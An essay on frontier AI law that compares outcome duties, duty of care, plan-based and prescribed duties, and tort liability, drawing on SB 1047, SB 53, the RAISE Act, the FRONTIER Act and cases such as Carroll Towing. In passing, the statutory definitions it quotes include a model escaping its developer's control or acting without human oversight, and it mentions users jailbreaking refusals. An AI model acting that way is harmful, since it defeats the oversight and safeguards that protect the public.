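# Outcome duties and prescribed practices in frontier AI legislation

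## Frontier AI laws and the four kinds of duty they can impose

Frontier AI legislation governs companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. All aim to prevent rare but very large harms, but they differ in what they require of developers. A legislature can set how safe a model must be and let the developer decide how to get there, or it can specify the tests the developer must run and the protections it must install. Most enacted laws fall between these two approaches.

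### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. US legislatures define the term by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) starts from the "foundation model", which is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (single calculations on a chip). New York and Illinois use the same threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU AI Act uses a different category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to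 it above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold.

The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for its danger. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023, gave three reasons for using it: within a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and its cost keeps small firms out of scope. They also doubted that it would work alone for long, because new methods may need less compute. A threshold also gives developers a reason to count compute in ways that keep them below it, much as bank customers split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting line. The three state laws add a revenue test, reserving their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding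 year.

These laws target catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Fraud, discrimination and job losses mostly fall outside this definition, however widespread they are.

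The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that recites a passage from a microbiology textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under this definition, but one that diagnoses why a particular culture keeps failing may well do so. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, drops the phrase "expert-level", covers any help with such a weapon "that is not publicly available", and adds cyber weapons to the list.

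### Evaluations and safeguards

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including attempts to make it misbehave. Evaluators may ask the model written questions, give it a task to complete with software tools, or compare how people perform with and without its help. A safeguard is a measure that makes a dangerous capability less likely to lead to harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, limit who may use the most capable versions, and protect the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) from theft.

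Developers are supposed to use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 summary of a longer white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager described a range of responses to a risk assessment, from release without restriction, through release with limits on how the model answers risky instructions, to no release until the risk falls. They acknowledged that both evaluations and safeguards have weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly found new capabilities in existing models by fine-tuning them, connecting them to tools or wording requests better, so a test that finds no dangerous capabilities is weak evidence that the model has none. Users have also found ways around refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. A developer can therefore run every customary test, install every customary safeguard and still release an unsafe model. Much of the disagreement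 over legal drafting is about who should be responsible when that happens.

### One aim, drafted four ways

The illustrative clauses below share the aim of preventing a frontier model from enabling a novice (someone without laboratory training) to make a dangerous pathogen. No legislature has enacted them in these words.

An outcome duty might read: *a developer shall not release a frontier model that gives a novice material help in making a pathogen capable of causing mass casualties.* The developer chooses all the tests and safeguards. A regulator or court decides whether the model meets the standard, and it needs its own evidence of what the model can do, which may be as hard to get as the developer's. The clause doesn't specify when this decision is made, so an agency might demand proof before release, or a court might take up the question after an outbreak.

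The duty of care is similar: *a developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its model from giving such help.* The developer again chooses the means, but the judge examines the precautions instead of the result. A developer that took every sensible step has complied even if an attacker later succeeds.

A plan-based duty, which scholars call management-based regulation, also leaves the choice of standard to the developer: *a developer shall write, publish and follow a plan stating how it determines whether a model could give a novice such help, and what it will do if so.* The developer decides how much help is too much, which tests count and what follows from a bad result. An auditor or attorney general can compare the developer's conduct with the plan at any time after publication. Skipping a promised test is a breach even if no harm results. The weakness is that a developer can comply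 by following a lax plan.

A state-of-the-art duty holds developers to a standard set by the field as a whole. The statute might say that *a developer shall test for such help, and guard against it, in accordance with the state of the art.* Researchers, rival developers and standards bodies establish which methods are good enough, and the developer chooses among those. A regulator or court, with the help of experts, judges that choice against the methods available when the developer acted. If trials with real novices replace written quizzes as the best available test, a developer that still relies on quizzes will no longer meet the standard, even though the statute has not been amended.

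A prescribed practice leaves the developer the least discretion. For example: *before release, a developer shall run the agency's published novice trial, and shall withhold the model if participants using it outperform the control group by more than the stated margin.* The legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, chooses the means. An inspector can check compliance from records without judging whether the model is safe, and the clause sets the developer's deadline. The quality of the protection depends on how well the agency designed the trial.

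The drafts would treat the following simple case differently. A developer gives its model a written virology exam and releases the model after it scores low. Six months later, an outside team finds that the same model, when connected to laboratory planning software, can coach novices through steps the exam didn't cover. No one has been harmed yet.

The developer has been in breach of the outcome duty since the day of release. Whether it breached the duty of care depends on whether a reasonable developer would have tested the model with tools attached. It breached the plan-based duty only if it had promised such a test in its plan. Compliance with the state-of-the-art duty depends on what the best practitioners were doing at the time of release, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about that. If the prescribed practice was the written exam, the developer has complied with the law even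 though a dangerous model is on the market.

### Specificity and timing

Debates about frontier AI law often merge two separate questions that run through these drafts. One is how specific the duty is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places legal requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as a requirement that developers evaluate models under a named protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct works, but they leave developers uncertain and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules over time. Among other stated assumptions, this advice depends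 on safety practices still being immature, developers being best placed to improve them, and regulators being better able to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. The paper concedes that anyone who rejects those assumptions may reasonably want more rules.

The other question is whether the law applies before harm, as with inspections, or only after it, as with lawsuits. The answer does not depend on whether the duty is vague or precise. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", a broad standard that the government would apply before anyone is hurt. In an ordinary negligence suit, a court applies an equally broad standard after the injury.

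Precise standards can also apply either before or after harm. Mandatory testing before release is the familiar case, but California's SB 813, a 2026 law on outside verifiers of AI systems, gives detailed technical standards legal weight only after harm has happened. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

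The distinction between what a duty requires and when it applies matters most for outcome duties, which can impose liability after harm or regulate a model before release. Critics sometimes treat them as simply a form of liability, and supporters sometimes present them as a way to avoid advance regulation. But if an agency must be satisfied that a model is safe before release, the duty imposes a heavy burden in advance, even if the statute names no test.

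### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The main statutes and bills sort roughly as follows.

| Law | Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Main kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Passed the legislature in 2024; the governor vetoed it | Duty of care, plus a written safety protocol |
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 1, 2026 | Plan-based |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Plan-based |
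| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted; disclosure duties start January 1, 2027, plan and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Plan-based, with an annual outside audit |
| SB 813 | California | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | None on developers; voluntary outside verification |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | European Union | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary | State of the art |
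| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US federal | Bill, not enacted | Plan-based, plus an outcome test that a verifier applies |

The frontier AI laws enacted by American states are very similar. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of what became SB 53, and the other states have followed the milder SB 53. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts how amendments signed in March 2026 addressed this by bringing the Act into line with California's law. The amendments clarified the paperwork requirements, but large developers covered by the Act will still write their own safety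 plans.

No enacted law in the table imposes only one kind of duty, though. SB 53 imposes a plan-based duty on large developers, who must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which alludes to the state of the art without requiring the developer to meet it. The statute also sets precise procedural rules. Developers must produce a report with listed contents at or before each release, and they have 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident (24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if lives are in imminent danger). The opening findings use the language of a duty of care, stating that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but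 the operative sections impose no such general duty.

Illinois and New York change the mix of duties slightly. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois audit is the first of its kind in US law. It tests whether a developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means whether it has kept its own promises. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The department could eventually use that power to add detailed requirements to what is now a plan-based law.

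The FRONTIER Act contains nearly the whole range of duties. Large developers would write and follow their own frameworks, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks by regulation. A third party would audit each year whether the developer had kept to its framework. For the very largest developers (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years), an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would apply an outcome test: the model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the pathogen example, this test is looser than the outcome clause drafted above, because a model that gave novices some real help could still pass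 if its expected benefits to medicine were large enough.

The bill's fate is uncertain. It was introduced in the House and referred to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The version introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill targets. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), which cites Politico, Trahan has been reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws, and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so she would have to introduce the reworked version as a new bill.

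Other federal proposals are more prescriptive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. This requirement prescribes a practice but leaves open how the switch should work and how anyone would test it.

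## A general duty of care against unreasonable risk

A duty of care, which requires only the precautions that a reasonable developer would take, is the least specific way to regulate how a developer behaves. American common law already imposes this duty on drivers, doctors and factory owners, who are liable for negligence if they breach it and cause a foreseeable injury. California's legislature included the duty in SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar rule in 2025, a ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk", but the state replaced it with a duty to publish and follow a plan.

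A duty of care concerns a developer's precautions, not their results. Under a guarantee of safety, by contrast, a developer would be in breach whenever the harm occurred, however much it had spent on prevention. A statute could also set a numerical risk limit, such as a one in 1,000 yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty event. A developer below that limit would have no legal reason to do more, even if another safeguard cost almost nothing, and a developer above it would be in breach even if it had done everything it could afford. Whether a duty of care requires a further precaution depends on how much it would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

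### Carroll Towing and The T.J. Hooper

The best-known statement of that comparison comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The companies behind the tugs argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

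Judge Learned Hand agreed with them in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A barge owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Since few precautions remove a danger entirely, the relevant P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability.

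Hand put no figures into the formula. He had reviewed thirteen earlier decisions about absent bargees, the oldest from 1843, and concluded that there could be no general rule, because the danger varies with the weather and how crowded the harbor is. He ruled only that in a busy wartime harbor, with crews constantly moving barges, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner could therefore recover only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

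Fifteen years earlier, he had dealt with the related question of whether a company can prove reasonable care by showing that it did what others in its trade did. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but the tugs' masters missed it because their private radio receivers did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, and it "never may set its own tests". He also gave a narrower ground, that there was no custom to appeal to because only some tugs carried receivers, and those tugs were right to carry them.

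A frontier developer that ran the same tests as its rivals would therefore have evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defense. If one laboratory adopted an effective new safeguard, a court could fault the others for lacking it. Hand's reasoning, however, depended on the receiver being cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. Few safeguards against the misuse of AI models have a comparable record, because users have often found ways around them.

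### When the probabilities are in dispute

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $2 million on another round of testing before release. Its own experts estimate that the tests and resulting fixes would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm by 0.5 percentage points. That would avert $5 million in expected harm (0.005 × $1 billion), so skipping the tests would be negligent. Another expert thinks the reduction is a hundred times smaller, 0.005 percentage points. On that estimate, the tests would avert only $50,000 in expected harm, and skipping them would be reasonable.

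Counting past cases cannot settle this disagreement, because harms on this scale are too rare to give a frequency. Laboratory measurements may show how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but the probability in the formula also depends on how many people will try to build a weapon, how many of them would have failed without the model, and whether they would have switched to another model.

The formula still settles some cases. Under either estimate, reasonable care requires any equally effective precaution that costs less than $50,000 and none that costs more than $5 million. Between those figures, the answer depends on which expert the judge believes. If the tests guarded against a pandemic that would do $100 billion of damage, the disputed range would run from $5 million to $500 million, and the $2 million tests would be worth paying for even on the sceptic's figure. Most of the harms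 also involve deaths, which a court would have to put a dollar value on or weigh without one.

The same arithmetic shows that a duty of care and a numerical limit can require different things. With the cap again at one in 1,000, a model with a one in 2,000 risk of causing $1 billion in harm meets it. But if a $100,000 filter would halve that risk, it would avert $250,000 of expected harm, so reasonable care requires the filter. If the risk is instead one in 500, and the only fix costs $10 million and lowers the risk to one in 1,000, the fix averts $1 million of expected harm. The cap then requires the developer to make the fix or withhold the model, but the cost comparison does not.

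### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled text sent to the governor, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

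The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm. It also barred them from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm. Because this second standard concerned the risk that remained after precautions, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution might still have had to withhold its model. In the terms of *Carroll Towing*, withholding the model is one more precaution, and its burden is the benefit that users would have had. The bill defined fifteen terms, including "person" and "model weight", but not "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk".

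An earlier draft was more demanding. It would have required the developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and to identify tests sufficient for that purpose, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Assurance depends on how confident anyone can be in the result, and immature tests might never support much confidence, whereas care depends on the steps the developer took. The commentator Zvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the later wording nobody had to prove anything or "fully prevent all harms". That slightly overstates the change, since the enrolled bill still required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general.

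Alongside these open standards, the California Legislature prescribed many procedures. Before training a covered model, a developer had to install cybersecurity protections, build a way to shut the model down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these provisions named a particular test or set a pass mark.

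The protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of care if they worked as planned, in terms objective enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer would therefore write down in advance what it thought reasonable care required, but a court would not have to accept its view. The court would also consider how faithfully the developer had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill made all these factors "relevant but not conclusive". Consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*, matching other developers would help a developer's case but would not guarantee that it won.

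The attorney general was responsible for enforcement. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. At the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could therefore reach about $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or an injunction before any harm had occurred.

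When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, he objected first to its scope (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He said any such law had to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with them. He did not object to reasonable care as a standard, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols should be mandatory.

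Most of these criticisms apply more to the size threshold and the prescribed procedures than to the duty of care. Ordinary negligence law has no size threshold and already requires more care when the danger is greater, so a developer whose model posed little risk would have had little to do under that duty alone. The annual audit and the shutdown capability, however, would have applied to every covered model regardless of its use. Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to answer. He pointed to risk guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing and that SB 1047 would have required developers to consider. Until that guidance existed, a court deciding what was reasonable would have had little to go on besides the developers' own practices and competing expert testimony.

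The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year. It dropped the liability provisions, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported, and relied on published safety plans instead.

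### The RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept SB 1047's bar on release but left out its general duty of reasonable care. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk. The bill defined neither phrase and listed no factors for courts to consider. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no one had been harmed, but injured people could not sue under the Act.

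Industry groups objected that the duty was impossible to meet. The AI Alliance Association said that developers could not foresee every harmful use and would probably keep advanced models out of New York, as quoted in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. But the bill covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, through a weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. If a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only when the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a better design, security measure or protocol could have prevented or lessened it. These conditions are ordinary ideas from negligence law. The objection is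 stronger against the word "unreasonable", which the bill did not define, because a developer that foresaw a misuse would still not know how much of that risk the law allowed.

Governor Hochul complained about specificity when she signed the Act that December, and she also made her signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in January, replaced the whole article. The new version dropped the bar on releasing models with unreasonable risk and the clause on appropriate safeguards. Large developers instead have the same plan-based duty as in California.

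The new text keeps reasonableness only in peripheral provisions. The legislative findings mention "reasonable precaution" and "due care", as California's do. The ban on misleading statements about a developer's risks also exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The duties themselves set no limit on the risk a developer may take, so a developer could satisfy them by following and honestly describing a lax framework.

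Vagueness was probably not the only reason for the change. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the revisions came after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. If the undefined standard had been the only problem, lawmakers could have kept the standard and defined it, or told an agency to define it.

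A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would take the second course. By July 1, 2028, the state office that administers the Act would have to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and review them every year. The regulator would apply the "unreasonable" standard when writing its rules, and developers would follow those rules. The Senate referred the bill to its Internet and Technology Committee.

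### The Senate talks of September 2026

The duty of care came up again in Washington that autumn, when US senators discussed a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI developers' products and request proof that the developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The senators included the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the lead Democratic negotiator, Amy Klobuchar. They were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe. That part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes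 the bill as a revision of one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, and cites a Politico report that the drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

In a negligence case, an injured person normally has to prove carelessness after the event. Under the proposal, the developer would have to show care on request, before anything had gone wrong. This change matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side with the burden of proof then loses. In the example of the $2 million tests, a plaintiff who could not establish the 0.5-point estimate would lose in court, but a developer who could not rule it out might have to run the tests to satisfy the commerce secretary.

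Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable. It considered the measure unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it, because President Trump had said that existing powers over technology companies were adequate. Like the FRONTIER Act, any bill the senators introduce in this Congress will lapse when the Congress ends unless it passes first.

### Whether the standard is too vague

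Critics of a general duty of care say that developers cannot know in advance what it requires. Defenders answer that courts routinely apply the same standard to people and companies that also had no detailed rules to follow.

The defenders are right about the easy cases, and there may be many of them. A developer would lose on almost any estimate of the probabilities if it released a powerful model without testing whether it could help with weapons, or left open a known way around its safeguards that it could have fixed in an afternoon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar point in defending SB 1047's bar on release, which it said would prohibit models "only in extreme cases". Courts can also decide cases without a general rule. Hand found no such rule for absent bargees, but he decided the *Anna C* case by considering the conditions in that harbor that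 week.

Hand, however, had evidence that a judge in a frontier AI case would lack. He had thirteen earlier rulings on similar absences. In *The T.J. Hooper* he could look at four other tows that had taken shelter that same afternoon after a milder forecast, and he remarked that courts seldom get such evidence of what impartial experts did in the same circumstances. Everyday negligence law depends on frequent accidents, through which judges, insurers and potential defendants gradually learn what counts as careful. Catastrophes from AI models would, with luck, be very rare. The first authoritative ruling on reasonable testing might come only after the disaster that the testing should have prevented, and a second might not follow for years.

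The objection is therefore strongest where a precaution is expensive and experts disagree widely about its effect. Delaying a release for several months is a likely example. In such cases, a developer might overspend out of caution or decide that a lawsuit is too unlikely to worry about, and it could not tell from the wording of the duty which course is lawful.

SB 1047 addressed this uncertainty through the written protocol, which would have guided developers and auditors on what to check without binding the court. If the bill had treated compliance with the protocol as proof of reasonable care, developers would have had certainty, but they would also have set their own legal standard. Because the legislature left the protocol inconclusive, the risk of a wrong guess would have fallen on the developer, which usually knows more about its model than anyone else does. An agency that could demand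 evidence before release, as the senators proposed, would reach decisions sooner than the courts could, but those decisions would clarify the standard for other developers only if the agency published its reasons.

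## Liability for harm as an alternative to rules made in advance

Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions and pays afterwards if its model injures someone. The law requires no particular test or safeguard in advance, and no official has to approve a release. The developer still has a reason to act early. If an accident would cost it $10 million and has a one in ten chance of happening, the developer gains by spending anything less than $1 million to prevent it. This incentive is weaker if the developer thinks that no one will sue or that it could never pay the full bill.

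### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, the rule behind the duty of care, the claimant has to prove that the developer was careless. At a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said such a claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognizes, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*).

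Under strict liability, those who cause harm are liable even if they took reasonable care. US courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. The rule matters most for the danger that remains after sensible precautions. If a developer has installed every reasonable safeguard and there is still a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion harm, that risk costs the developer nothing under negligence. Under strict liability it has an expected cost of $1 million, so the developer has a reason to look for better safeguards, or to hold the model back if releasing it is worth less than $1 million.

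Product liability covers people harmed by a defective product, whether or not they bought it. A claimant can argue that the maker built the product wrongly, designed it badly or failed to warn about it. US law holds makers strictly liable for badly built products, but for design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes. The ruling did not find the chatbot defective. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary on the same case, argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make such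 decisions consistent or fair.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls accidents better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risky activity, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might never be sued, and how much each system costs to run. The hard case for frontier AI is a pandemic that starts when an attacker without laboratory training gets past a model's refusals, makes a pathogen with the model's help and releases it.

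One reason to prefer liability is that companies often know more about a risk than regulators do, and a regulator that knows less will tend to require the wrong precautions. Frontier developers hold the model weights, usage logs and test results, so on most questions they know more than any agency. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because governments have intelligence about who is trying to build them and employ specialists who know which steps are hard. Neither developers nor agencies can yet reliably predict what a new model will be able to do once users connect it to other tools, so neither has an advantage on that question.

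Liability fails most clearly when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer is liable for a pandemic that kills a million people, and a court values each death at $10 million, a figure close to those US agencies use when they assess safety rules. The harm is $10 trillion, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay 5 percent of it before going bankrupt. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points would avert $10 billion of expected harm, so society should want it. But it would save the developer only $500 million in expected payments, so a developer that considered only liability would leave it out.

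The chance of escaping a suit reduces the incentive further. Investigators might never catch the attacker, or might be unable to tell which model helped. If the attacker ran a downloadable model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. If the developer expects investigators to trace the harm to it only one time in four, the $500 million becomes $125 million. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that even victims of job discrimination by AI systems may struggle to recognize or prove that a system caused their loss.

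Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts become involved only when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to pay staff and inspect companies every year even if nothing goes wrong. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for household ladders, because only a handful of companies would need inspecting and preventing one catastrophe would justify the cost of centuries of oversight.

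In the pathogen case, limited assets and the difficulty of tracing blame outweigh liability's lower running costs and any benefit from the developer's better knowledge. Shavell likewise thought the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But liability could control much of the harm from a model that corrupts a company's records or breaks into a hospital's network, because the victim knows that something has happened, logs may identify the source, and a large developer can afford the damages.

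Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), models accidents under both liability and regulation. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator has imperfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Neither is always better, and using them together is generally best for society. Under a combined system, a rule can guard against the worst harms, while the threat of a suit gives companies a reason to do more than the rule requires when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

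### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil proposes changes to make liability work better for catastrophic harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main article, he faults current US law for requiring proof of negligence and for limiting punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish or deter. He would replace the negligence requirement with strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases of smaller harm.

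In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses a model to make a toxin that sickens 20 people in one town, and the police catch him. The victims' losses come to $50 million. The court finds that the weakness that let the model help him also created a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the chance of such a poisoning was one in 100 when the developer decided to release the model, its expected cost from compensation alone would have been $500,000. To make the developer bear the pandemic risk as well, the court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages, because a one in 100 chance of paying $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion.

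The developer would then have a reason to prevent the pandemic even though no one could collect damages afterward. Weil's proposal also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice of a talk he gave there, describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance would provide money for damages beyond the developer's own assets, and an insurer would have reason to examine the model before setting a price.

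Insurers may not want to cover this liability, however. They set premiums from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. A single event could also produce claims from every policyholder's customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Some US states forbid insurance against punitive damages, on the ground that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment. Requiring developers to carry more cover than any insurer would sell would amount to banning release. A legislature might want such a ban, but it ought to enact it openly.

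The punitive award can also be more than a developer can pay. The imagined developer, worth $500 billion, could pay $100 billion, but if the pandemic risk had been ten times higher, the award would have been $1 trillion. Weil's method therefore extends the range of risk that liability can control, but it fails for the most reckless companies and for small ones. US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, and the $100 billion award is 2,000 times the $50 million compensation in the example.

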